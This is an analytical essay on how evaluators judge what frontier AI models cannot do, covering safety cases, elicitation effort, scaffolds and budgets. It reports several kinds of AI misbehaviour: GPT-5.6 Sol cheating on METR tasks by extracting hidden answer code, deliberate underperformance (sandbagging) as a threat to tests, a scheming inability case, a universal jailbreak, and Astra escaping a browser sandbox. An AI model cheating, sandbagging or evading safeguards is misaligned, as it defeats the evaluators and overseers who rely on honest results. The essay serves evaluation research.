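A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. An inability safety case is an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to do serious harm, even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might break that claim into specific capabilities the system must not have, then provide evidence that it lacks each one.

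Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. The template moves from a general claim to particular test results:

- The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- The developer lists the easiest ways in which the model could cause such a risk. In one example, it helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
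- The developer chooses proxy tasks, here hacking challenges, that test the skills this would require. It sets the threshold by estimating how non-experts and apprentices would do without the model.
- The evaluators show that the model scores below the threshold and that they did not under-elicit it.

For Goemans and colleagues, how much elicitation is needed depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for a threat model with unsophisticated attackers. In the most demanding cases, evaluators should keep improving prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. This standard is stricter than METR's stopping rule, which does not require diminishing returns.

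The template also acknowledges that its argument could fail if other developers keep better elicitation methods secret, or if a state owns a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make excellent training data. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to guard against both. They also accept following METR's guidelines as indirect evidence of adequate elicitation. Since METR described those guidelines as guesses, following them shows that the evaluators were careful, but not that *d* was high.

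Goemans and colleagues noted that their claims were binary, and suggested assigning a probability to each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them, so separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise that figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found the probabilities hard to obtain but thought that estimating them could improve a safety case.

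In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Doing so would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and sufficient awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind offered the model's poor results on tests of these abilities as evidence that it lacked them. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers asked whether each body of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

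The reviewers judged that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claims, such as that the model does not reliably show this level of stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks these abilities in real use. They also thought that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that tests of outward behaviour alone could not justify such a high-stakes decision. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests, which allowed outsiders to find the weak steps.

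### Inability claims about three OpenAI models

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers two threats: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that acquires and defends the resources it needs to operate independently of people. METR judged that OpenAI's models were unlikely to pose either threat over the following six months if trends held.

Two checks suggest that the test could have detected a much stronger model. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also combined the best agent's result on each task into an imaginary composite agent, which reached a time horizon of about ten hours, so the tasks could measure far longer horizons than the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR found. METR warns that the composite is biased upward because it collects every agent's luckiest results.

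METR also tried assumptions that favoured the model. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the agent cheated. When it instead counted successful cheating as legitimate and dropped the seven problematic tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far from the level that concerned METR. The cheating monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models, which is a positive control for the monitor but not for the capability test.

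To leave a margin in its 20-hour bound, METR took the 97.5th percentile of its projections and added 60 days' growth in case OpenAI had used similar models internally before release. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR chose 20 hours after considering other ways of making the projection.

METR could not determine from any of these checks whether OpenAI knew of a much better way to run the model, so it relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance about elicitation techniques. A reader who doubts that assurance should assume a lower *d* than METR did.

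**GPT-5.6 Sol.** Seven months later, METR's own test carried much less weight. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

- As failures, they gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
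- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours.
- Without them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks had no data left.

Counting a run in which the agent cheated as a failure can understate its ability, since it may also have been able to do the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits work it did not do. METR considered none of the figures robust but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not significantly beyond existing ones.

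In terms of the formula, METR's conclusion rests mostly on a low *p*. That can be a sound basis for a judgement, but a trend cannot predict a model that departs from it, so the conclusion could be wrong for such a model. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

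The result also shows how hard METR's later check can be to carry out. One estimate, 11.3 hours, is below the 20-hour bound from November, but the other two are far above it. The projection ended before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so these figures neither confirm nor refute it.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol,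 one level lower.

OpenAI no longer had grounds to say that Astra lacked the capability, though it was not yet claiming that Astra had it. That was enough for OpenAI to extend its monitoring and pause internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Experts had tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. If OpenAI had waited for this judgement before taking precautions, it would have worked under the weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

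### When the detection probability is a guess

The main objection to this view is that evaluators rarely know *d*. Someone who sets *d* at 0.95 instead of 0.5 lowers the probability of a dangerous capability from 33% to 5% without having learned anything. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues declined to publish numerical estimates because they considered the necessary probabilities "highly subjective" and because the pieces of evidence overlapped too much to treat as independent. A developer under pressure to release a model also has a motive to overestimate *d*.

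Defenders of the view can reply that a decision seldom needs an exact value. If the developer can accept a probability *q* that the model has the capability after all, the formula gives the lowest detection probability that will do:

*d* ≥ (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*))

If the prior probability that a model has the capability is *p* = 0.5, and the developer accepts a probability of *q* = 0.05 that the model has it despite failing the test, then the test's detection probability *d* must be about 0.95. If the developer accepts only 1%, *d* must be about 0.99. If the prior probability is only 10%, a *d* of about 0.53 is enough for the 5% limit. Evaluators can then argue about a more definite question, such as whether their test would have caught 19 out of 20 models with the capability. Positive controls and independent scaffolds provide direct evidence on this. A developer that releases a model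 because it failed a test is acting as if *d* were high, even if it refuses to estimate *d*.

Second teams could also measure an error rate for inability claims without guessing *p* or *d*. If they re-examined 40 claims and overturned eight, at least a fifth of those claims would have been wrong. The true share would probably be higher, because the second teams would miss some capabilities too. The measured rate would apply only to similar models and tasks.

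The reply is weakest for a capability that no model has yet shown. Before some model could carry out Astra's attacks on protected browsers, evaluators would have had no positive control for them and no earlier claims of the same kind to re-examine. Goemans and colleagues face a similar difficulty with entirely new types of cyberattack, and rely on monitoring after release because developers may be unable to test for them in advance. For known dangers, evaluators can still use controls on easier tasks and leave a margin for the added difficulty of the hard ones, but they have to estimate that difficulty without having seen a model complete the hard tasks.

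## The view that capability belongs to a model together with its setup

The lower-bound view and the documented-effort view disagree about how well a failed test can show whether a model has a capability, but both assume that the model by itself either has it or lacks it. A third view rejects that assumption and holds that "Can this model repair the payment fault?" has no answer until someone specifies the scaffold, the tools, the budget and the operator (the person who directs the agent and judges its work). The ten failures in the shop case would then be a finding about one configuration.

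Someone who holds the lower-bound view suspects that the model may have an ability that the ten runs missed. On the third view, the runs need not have missed anything. The agent fails with a basic scaffold and 2 million tokens, it might succeed with a debugger and 20 million, and neither result corrects the other. What evaluators estimate is a probability with five conditions:

*P*(success | model, scaffold, tools, budget, operator)

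If a report of the result mentions only the model, it makes an untested claim. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, calls scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties".

### Money and skill

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI describes capability as "often resource-dependent rather than a fixed quantity". It adds that even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network in one run out of 50, and each run costs $20. If the runs are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, a break-in costs $1,000 on average. A criminal group could easily afford that, but a teenager might not be able to. Evaluators who ran this agent ten times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no successes (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817).

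Attackers also differ in what they can do with a model. UK AISI lists three differences: technical skill in applying elicitation methods, knowledge of the subject (needed to write good prompts and assess the output), and access to computing power for elaborate methods such as teams of agents. Agent tests often leave out the operator's contribution, because nobody intervenes during a run. In the shop case, an experienced payments engineer might notice within minutes that the agent was editing the wrong module and redirect it. Ten failures by an unattended agent are therefore weak evidence about what the engineer and the agent could do together.

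The operator's skill can also determine whether a model complies at all. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that maintained the pattern across turns. A less skilled operator with the same model might have seen only refusals.

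### Did the setup reveal the capability or supply it?

If the setup matters this much, it can be hard to say what a success shows about the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, treats even a simple use of a language model as a system with two parts, the model and the elicitation method. In its example, a model that can add can also multiply if the prompt fully explains and demonstrates how to multiply using addition. It is then unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability the model already had or gave it a new one.

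Suppose a model has to work out what a shop owes each customer it charged twice, including simple interest at 4% a year. One customer paid an extra £80 and waited 73 days for the refund, so the correct answer is £80.64. The model gets it wrong, and the evaluators try four kinds of help.

**A clearer instruction.** The original prompt did not mention interest, and the model answered £80. When the prompt stated the interest rate, the model answered £80.64. The credit for the correct answer belongs to the model, because the evaluators left out part of the question and the model did all the work.

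The model writes down the right formula for each refund but makes mistakes in the multiplication. With a calculator, it gets every refund right. This shows that the model can choose the right calculation, but not that it can do the arithmetic itself. The result supports the claim "this model can work out refunds", because anyone using it for that purpose would have a calculator, but it does not support "this model can multiply reliably".

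The shop's records are messy. Some apparent duplicates are separate orders, and some customers have already been refunded. Without help, the model refunds the wrong people. It succeeds when the evaluators give it a task-specific plan to match payments by order number, remove those already refunded, count the days, and apply the formula. But the evaluators have done the part that the model got wrong, so the success belongs to the model and the plan together. If the scaffold had only told the model to make a plan, and the model had thought of these steps itself, the success would belong to the model.

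**A full solution in the prompt.** The prompt contains the finished list of refunds, and the model repeats £80.64, which shows that it can copy. The evaluators can confirm that it copied by changing the customer's extra payment to £90 and leaving the list unchanged. A model that does the calculation will answer £90.72, while one that copies will still answer £80.64.

This series has no sharp line between revealing a capability and supplying it. The multiplication prompt falls somewhere between the plan and the full solution, because it contains the whole method but not the answer to a new problem.

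Whether the model or the supplied help gets credit for a success affects what the success predicts, even though a break-in does the same damage either way. A model that makes its own plan for the refunds can probably plan similar tasks, whereas a model that needed the evaluators' plan may fail if the records have a different problem. If only an expert could have written that plan, the success is also poor evidence about what a novice could do with the model.

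In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to build harnesses for a weaker one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The tests were four sets of questions about what characters in a story or scene believe and want. Each builder could practise on 195 questions and revise its harness, and the researchers then ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91.

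Much of this gain came from moving reasoning out of GPT-5.4-mini into ordinary program code, and from sending different types of question to different procedures. On one of the four sets, the best harnesses reduced the questions to fixed rules. In these ways, the harness did work that the model had done unreliably. Some of the gain also came from forcing answers into the required format, which looks more like removing an obstacle. The score of 0.91 combines both effects, so it does not show that GPT-5.4-mini could reason at that level all along. Qian and colleagues propose using the quality of a harness to measure the ability of the model that built it.

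Evaluators can partly separate the two effects by controlling what they supply. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, divides a task into steps and identifies which earlier steps each one depends on. It then defines the capability on a step *X* as

Cap(*X*; *a*) = *P*(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*))

Here *X* = 1 means that the model gets the step right, and "do" means that the evaluators set the state *A* of the earlier steps themselves. They measure the step three times:

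- Natural capability: they supply nothing.
- Intrinsic capability: they supply correct results for the earlier steps.
- Resilience capability: they supply false results for the earlier steps.

In the shop case, the agent has to find the faulty line before it can repair it. Suppose it makes the repair in none of ten runs without help, but in nine of ten when the evaluators name the line. Then its main weakness is finding the fault. But the method depends on a correct list of steps. If naming the line also reveals how to fix it, the higher success rate overstates the agent's skill at repairs.

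Counting only the successes a model achieves without help would not solve the problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that some scaffolds let a model do things it cannot do at all alone, such as playing the video game Minecraft. No current language model can play Minecraft or repair the shop's software without a scaffold, but knowing this does not help anyone decide whether to release a model.

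### Competence and performance

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have tried to define capability separately from the circumstances of a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity", and performance is "how the system actually behaves when prompted to express its knowledge". A system that has the competence may therefore fail because of a limit on performance, such as poor memory or an unsuitable way of answering.

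Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers showed them objects that seemed to float, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. They apparently knew that unsupported objects fall, but poor control of their hands may have hidden this knowledge.

The same distinction can strengthen a negative result. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because Nim failed even though he didn't have to speak.

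Firestone reaches a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. He accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability, but argues that few superficial explanations for the failure are left. His position is close to the documented-effort view.

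Removing obstacles can require different tests for different systems. In another of his examples, people recognised objects in cropped images until the crop became too small, and then their accuracy fell abruptly. The accuracy of networks on the same crops fell gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects differently. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. When another team used crops chosen to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy also fell abruptly. METR similarly found, when it adapted its scaffold to o1-preview, that identical conditions can put one system at a disadvantage.

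*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that psychologists apply the distinction between competence and performance in both directions with people, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it from anxiety. With language models, researchers have used the distinction almost only to discount successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a failure can mislead. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to give its answer in the format that a test of reasoning about beliefs requires, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it can do this reasoning.

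The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) developed a definition of capability for machine learning. As *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises it, a model has a capability if, under a set of appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". Lucky successes don't count, because success has to be reliable. The definition also excludes successes that come from memorising the answers or gaming the test.

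One can say that a model is "trying" to calculate refunds, without implying that it has intentions, if its answers change when the payments change but stay the same when only the wording of the request changes. The model that copied £80.64 from the prompt fails this check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can calculate refunds.

On this definition, a failure counts against a capability only if the model was trying. If the shop's agent refuses the task in four of its ten runs, only the other six are evidence about its skill. Those six show that it does not reliably succeed under these conditions. To show inability, evaluators would need reason to believe that it would also fail under every other appropriate set of conditions. One awkward case is a model trained to refuse a harmful task so thoroughly that no prompt can make it try. It might succeed if it tried, so the definition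 may still class it as capable, although no user could get the harmful result from it.

Both definitions treat capability as something the model itself has, and the scaffold as a circumstance that helps or hinders it, which seems to contradict the third view. Its defenders can answer that the word "appropriate" still makes capability depend on the setup. Somebody has to decide whether a calculator, an expert's plan or a budget of 100 million tokens is an appropriate condition, and whether the same model counts as capable will depend on that decision.

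A definition based on the model's internals would avoid that choice. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* considers a definition under which a model can add if some part of its neural network can perform addition, even if that part is never active. Evaluators would then look for the mechanism instead of testing one setup after another. The survey notes that technical problems limit this approach in practice, and a mechanism for breaking into a computer network would be much harder to find than one for addition.

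### What a regulator can do with a relative answer

The main objection to the third view is practical. A regulator has to decide whether a developer may release a model, and a list of success rates for different setups does not settle that. A developer could also exploit the view by testing a weak setup, reporting the failure accurately, and dismissing a later success as a finding about a different system.

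Defenders reply that a threat model makes the question definite, and that the documented-effort view needs one too. The incomplete question "Can the model break into a company's network?" can be answered once it is expanded to "Can someone with no training in hacking, $500 and publicly available tools use it to break into a typical small company's network within a month?" OpenAI takes this approach when it says that tests of safeguards should match the adversary and tests of capability should use the setup "a capable user would reasonably use".

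The regulator can then ask whether the chance of success is acceptably low in every setup such a person could use. The answer for one model can differ between threat models. For example, if novices cannot cause serious harm with a model but a well-funded team of experts can, a regulator might allow a monitored service but object to publishing the weights.

The reply works only if the threat model is good. A developer that assumes an incompetent attacker will get a reassuring answer, so the regulator or an independent reviewer should agree on the threat model before the tests begin. Some threats have no malicious operator. If the worry is that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes, the relevant setup is the access and tools the developer gives it, and any it could obtain for itself.

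Even a precise threat model leaves more setups than anyone can test, so evaluators still have to estimate the detection probability. The third view is most convincing as an account of what an inability claim has to specify, but it doesn't establish how many failures evaluators need to see before making such a claim.

### Four questions of fact

How much weight a failure deserves now depends largely on four questions that evaluators can investigate:

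- **How much do better prompts and scaffolds change results?** If competent evaluators soon reach a point where further work adds little, their failures can support a claim of inability. If large gains often appear late, the lower-bound view is safer. If the best scaffold varies from model to model and task to task, a score without its setup means little.
- **How much does a larger budget change results?** When success levels off as the budget grows, evaluators have some reason to think that more money would not help. When it is still rising at the largest budget they tried, their result applies only up to that budget.
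- **Can evaluators identify the cause of a failure?** The documented-effort view needs them to distinguish a broken tool or a refusal from a missing skill. If they usually cannot, fixing the failures they happen to understand will not make the remaining ones much more informative.
- **Could the model be underperforming deliberately?** Better scaffolds and larger budgets help a model that is trying to succeed. A model that is holding back might fail in all of them, and its failures would look like consistent evidence of inability.

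## How much better prompts and scaffolds change results

In several experiments since 2024, the gains from better prompts and scaffolds ranged from undetectable to more than 30 percentage points.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR wanted a rough figure for the safety margin that its evaluation protocol recommends. It assembled 195 tasks of 12 kinds, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering difficult questions with the help of the web. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, and its score had stopped rising by that point.

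METR first ran successive versions of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. The earliest was the base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or act as an assistant, and the latest was the June 2023 update. METR then kept that update and improved the scaffold in stages. It adopted OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

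The base model completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 update completed 30%, so OpenAI's training added about as much as METR gained by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's work on the scaffold raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant change. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the margin of error on the 8-point gain would be about 8.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points.

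METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it as an agent. Making a model perform worse was easier. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two agents that other programmers had published, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

METR gave several reasons its estimates might be too high. It included some kinds of task only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at one, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. It also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so some of the 25-point gain from training may be due to better prompting.

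Other limits could have made the estimates too low. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks had little to do with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had probably optimised its models more for everyday programming than for breaking into networks, so easy improvements may have remained in the areas where a false negative would matter most. METR expected that agents could still improve substantially.

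### Three scaffolds, five models

GPT-4 is long out of date, but METR's result suggests a hypothesis about current models: the better a model already is, the less it should depend on its scaffold. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, registered a prediction of this kind before he collected the data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026). GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave each of five models three attempts at every question in each of these scaffolds:

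- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater: the model plays three roles. The planner divides up the task, the actor carries out the parts, and the rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor: the model writes a plan without using any tools, then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out.

The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, in percentage points.

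| Model | All runs | Without runs that hit a software defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap, at 28 points. It scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. On the easier questions, the gaps shrank as Starace had predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus (again without the defective runs). They did not shrink this way on the harder questions, where Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct for all three Claude models, but the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from zero.

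The 28-point figure should be read with some caution. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its client software could not read, which made the request fail. This mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two scaffolds with a planner. Counting the affected runs as wrong answers lowers those scaffolds' scores for a reason unrelated to planning. Excluding those runs is reasonable, but it leaves each scaffold with a different mix of questions. Because the error arose when the agent fetched web pages, the excluded runs may have involved harder questions than the rest. This makes the 14 points in the other column the more cautious estimate.

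The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. Some of Opus's 28-point gain may therefore come from the tools rather than from planning or review. Evaluators can still use the figure to estimate how much another setup could add, because tools are part of the setup, but it is weaker evidence about why the score rose. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure. Haiku scored only 22.6% on the easier questions in planner-then-executor, clearly below its score in either of the other scaffolds. A scaffold's structure alone can evidently make a weaker model perform much worse.

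Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering, but switched reasoning off to limit the cost. A written plan may partly replace this reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller when reasoning is on, as it is in normal use. He also completed only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, leaving half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level incomplete. He designed, ran and analysed the study alone, though he published his code.

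Subtracting the worst of three scores from the best exaggerates small differences. The result is never negative, so chance would produce some gap even if the three scaffolds were equally good. Chance could explain much of GPT-5.5's 6-point gap, but it could hardly explain gaps of more than 20 points.

Better results did not require more tool calls. On the harder questions, agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor was both the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, so evaluators who tested Gemini in ReAct would have recorded a lower score at a higher cost per correct answer.

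### Scaffolds that developers built for their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised the scaffolds of their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe, and some readers suspected that this led it to underestimate the models. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe, which METR first developed for o1-preview, asks several copies of the model to advise, propose actions and rate the proposals before every step.

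The commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, brought no detectable gain. METR resampled its data many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so any difference probably favoured Triframe. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

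METR checked whether it had put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. It read transcripts from tasks where they had done much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code also still seemed to be improving near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

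The transcripts suggest that the extra engineering didn't help because people usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

These comparisons could easily have missed a modest gain because METR's time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. METR also tested the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex much better. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller improvement could still be considerable. The commercial scaffolds also had to beat the better of METR's own two scaffolds for each model, which preliminary measurements suggested was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

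OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least a baseline run in Codex when they test its models' capabilities, because users are likely to work through that interface. OpenAI makes Codex and has an interest in how its models score, so the request is not independent evidence that Codex draws out their best performance. METR's result for GPT-5 provides no evidence of this either. Codex can still be a sensible minimum. Evaluators who run it alongside another scaffold and report the better result only have to pay for the extra runs. If they replaced a scaffold that already suited the model with Codex, they might measure less capability.

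### Large gains from extra help

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of human-checked software problems. Their deliberately simple scaffold gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, allowed at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and deleted the oldest messages when the context window was full. The model solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

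These 29 points reflect more than the scaffold's design. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds often use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Someone repairing ordinary software could use the same stages, so the result shows that the simple scaffold understated what a determined user could achieve. But the 62.2% is the best entry on a public leaderboard where many teams had competed to improve on these same problems, so a user with a new kind of problem might gain less.

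Pimpale and colleagues also forecast what agents would score by January 2026 with low and high elicitation. They expected 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. They attributed the much smaller gap on Cybench to far fewer people having worked on improving scores there. A small difference between scaffolds may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard to build a better one.

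Small changes to prompts and scaffolds sometimes produce large gains. In an experiment in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems to the taste of a hidden judge. It could learn the judge's taste only from a limited number of ratings. The researchers told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and advised it to keep testing different ideas. Whenever it submitted an answer, they replaced it with a fresh agent, which received the saved files and a summary of the work so far. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every limit tested. GPT-5.5 was told only that the task was learnable, and its normalised score rose from 0.133 to 0.412.

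Demanding more effort from the agent worked badly. When the researchers made it use 95% of its ratings before it could finish, it spent many of them on prompts it had already tested. When they kept telling it to work harder, it claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had reached its limit or run out of ideas, with more than half of its ratings left on average. A complex scaffold in which a manager agent divided the ratings among other agents did not help.

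The statement that high scores are possible is information a user might not have, but it doesn't include anything about what the judge likes. If a human engineer has repaired the payment fault, the shop's evaluators could fairly tell their agent that it is repairable. The doubling may not carry over to their task, because the experiment tested only one kind of task.

A scaffold can also take over work that the model does badly. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, had an agent read the failed runs of small models and revise their harnesses. They tried three models on seven routine business tasks, and performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations. For example, one small model approved equipment budgets with 75% accuracy in a generic harness and 98.3% in a revised one. A much larger model reached 97.3% in the generic harness. The revised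 harness gave the small model a fixed plan, removed tools it didn't need, and stopped it from sending the same message twice.

This help resembles the expert's plan for calculating refunds, where success depended on both the model and the plan. It worked best when every case followed the same procedure. Accuracy rose by 21.1% when Yang and colleagues moved from the most varied cases to the most uniform. More capable small models also gained more (48.8% against 15.5%), which suggests that a harness cannot fully replace skills that the model lacks. Their larger gain is another reason to doubt that scaffolds matter less as models improve.

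### What the agent can remember

Some of the largest differences come from how a scaffold handles a history that has grown too long. Truncation deletes the oldest part, while context compaction replaces it with a summary. Suppose the shop's agent discovers at step 5 that the payment module resends requests after a timeout. By step 40, truncation may have deleted this information, so the agent has to rediscover it or work without it. A good summary would keep it in one sentence, though a poor one could leave it out.

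The effect is easy to see on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need, so a score of 50% doesn't mean it completed half the games. Leading models scored almost nothing at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

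OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

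When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model with settings from its own product. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it uses no provider-specific settings for its official scores so that comparisons between companies are fair.

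In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

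| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
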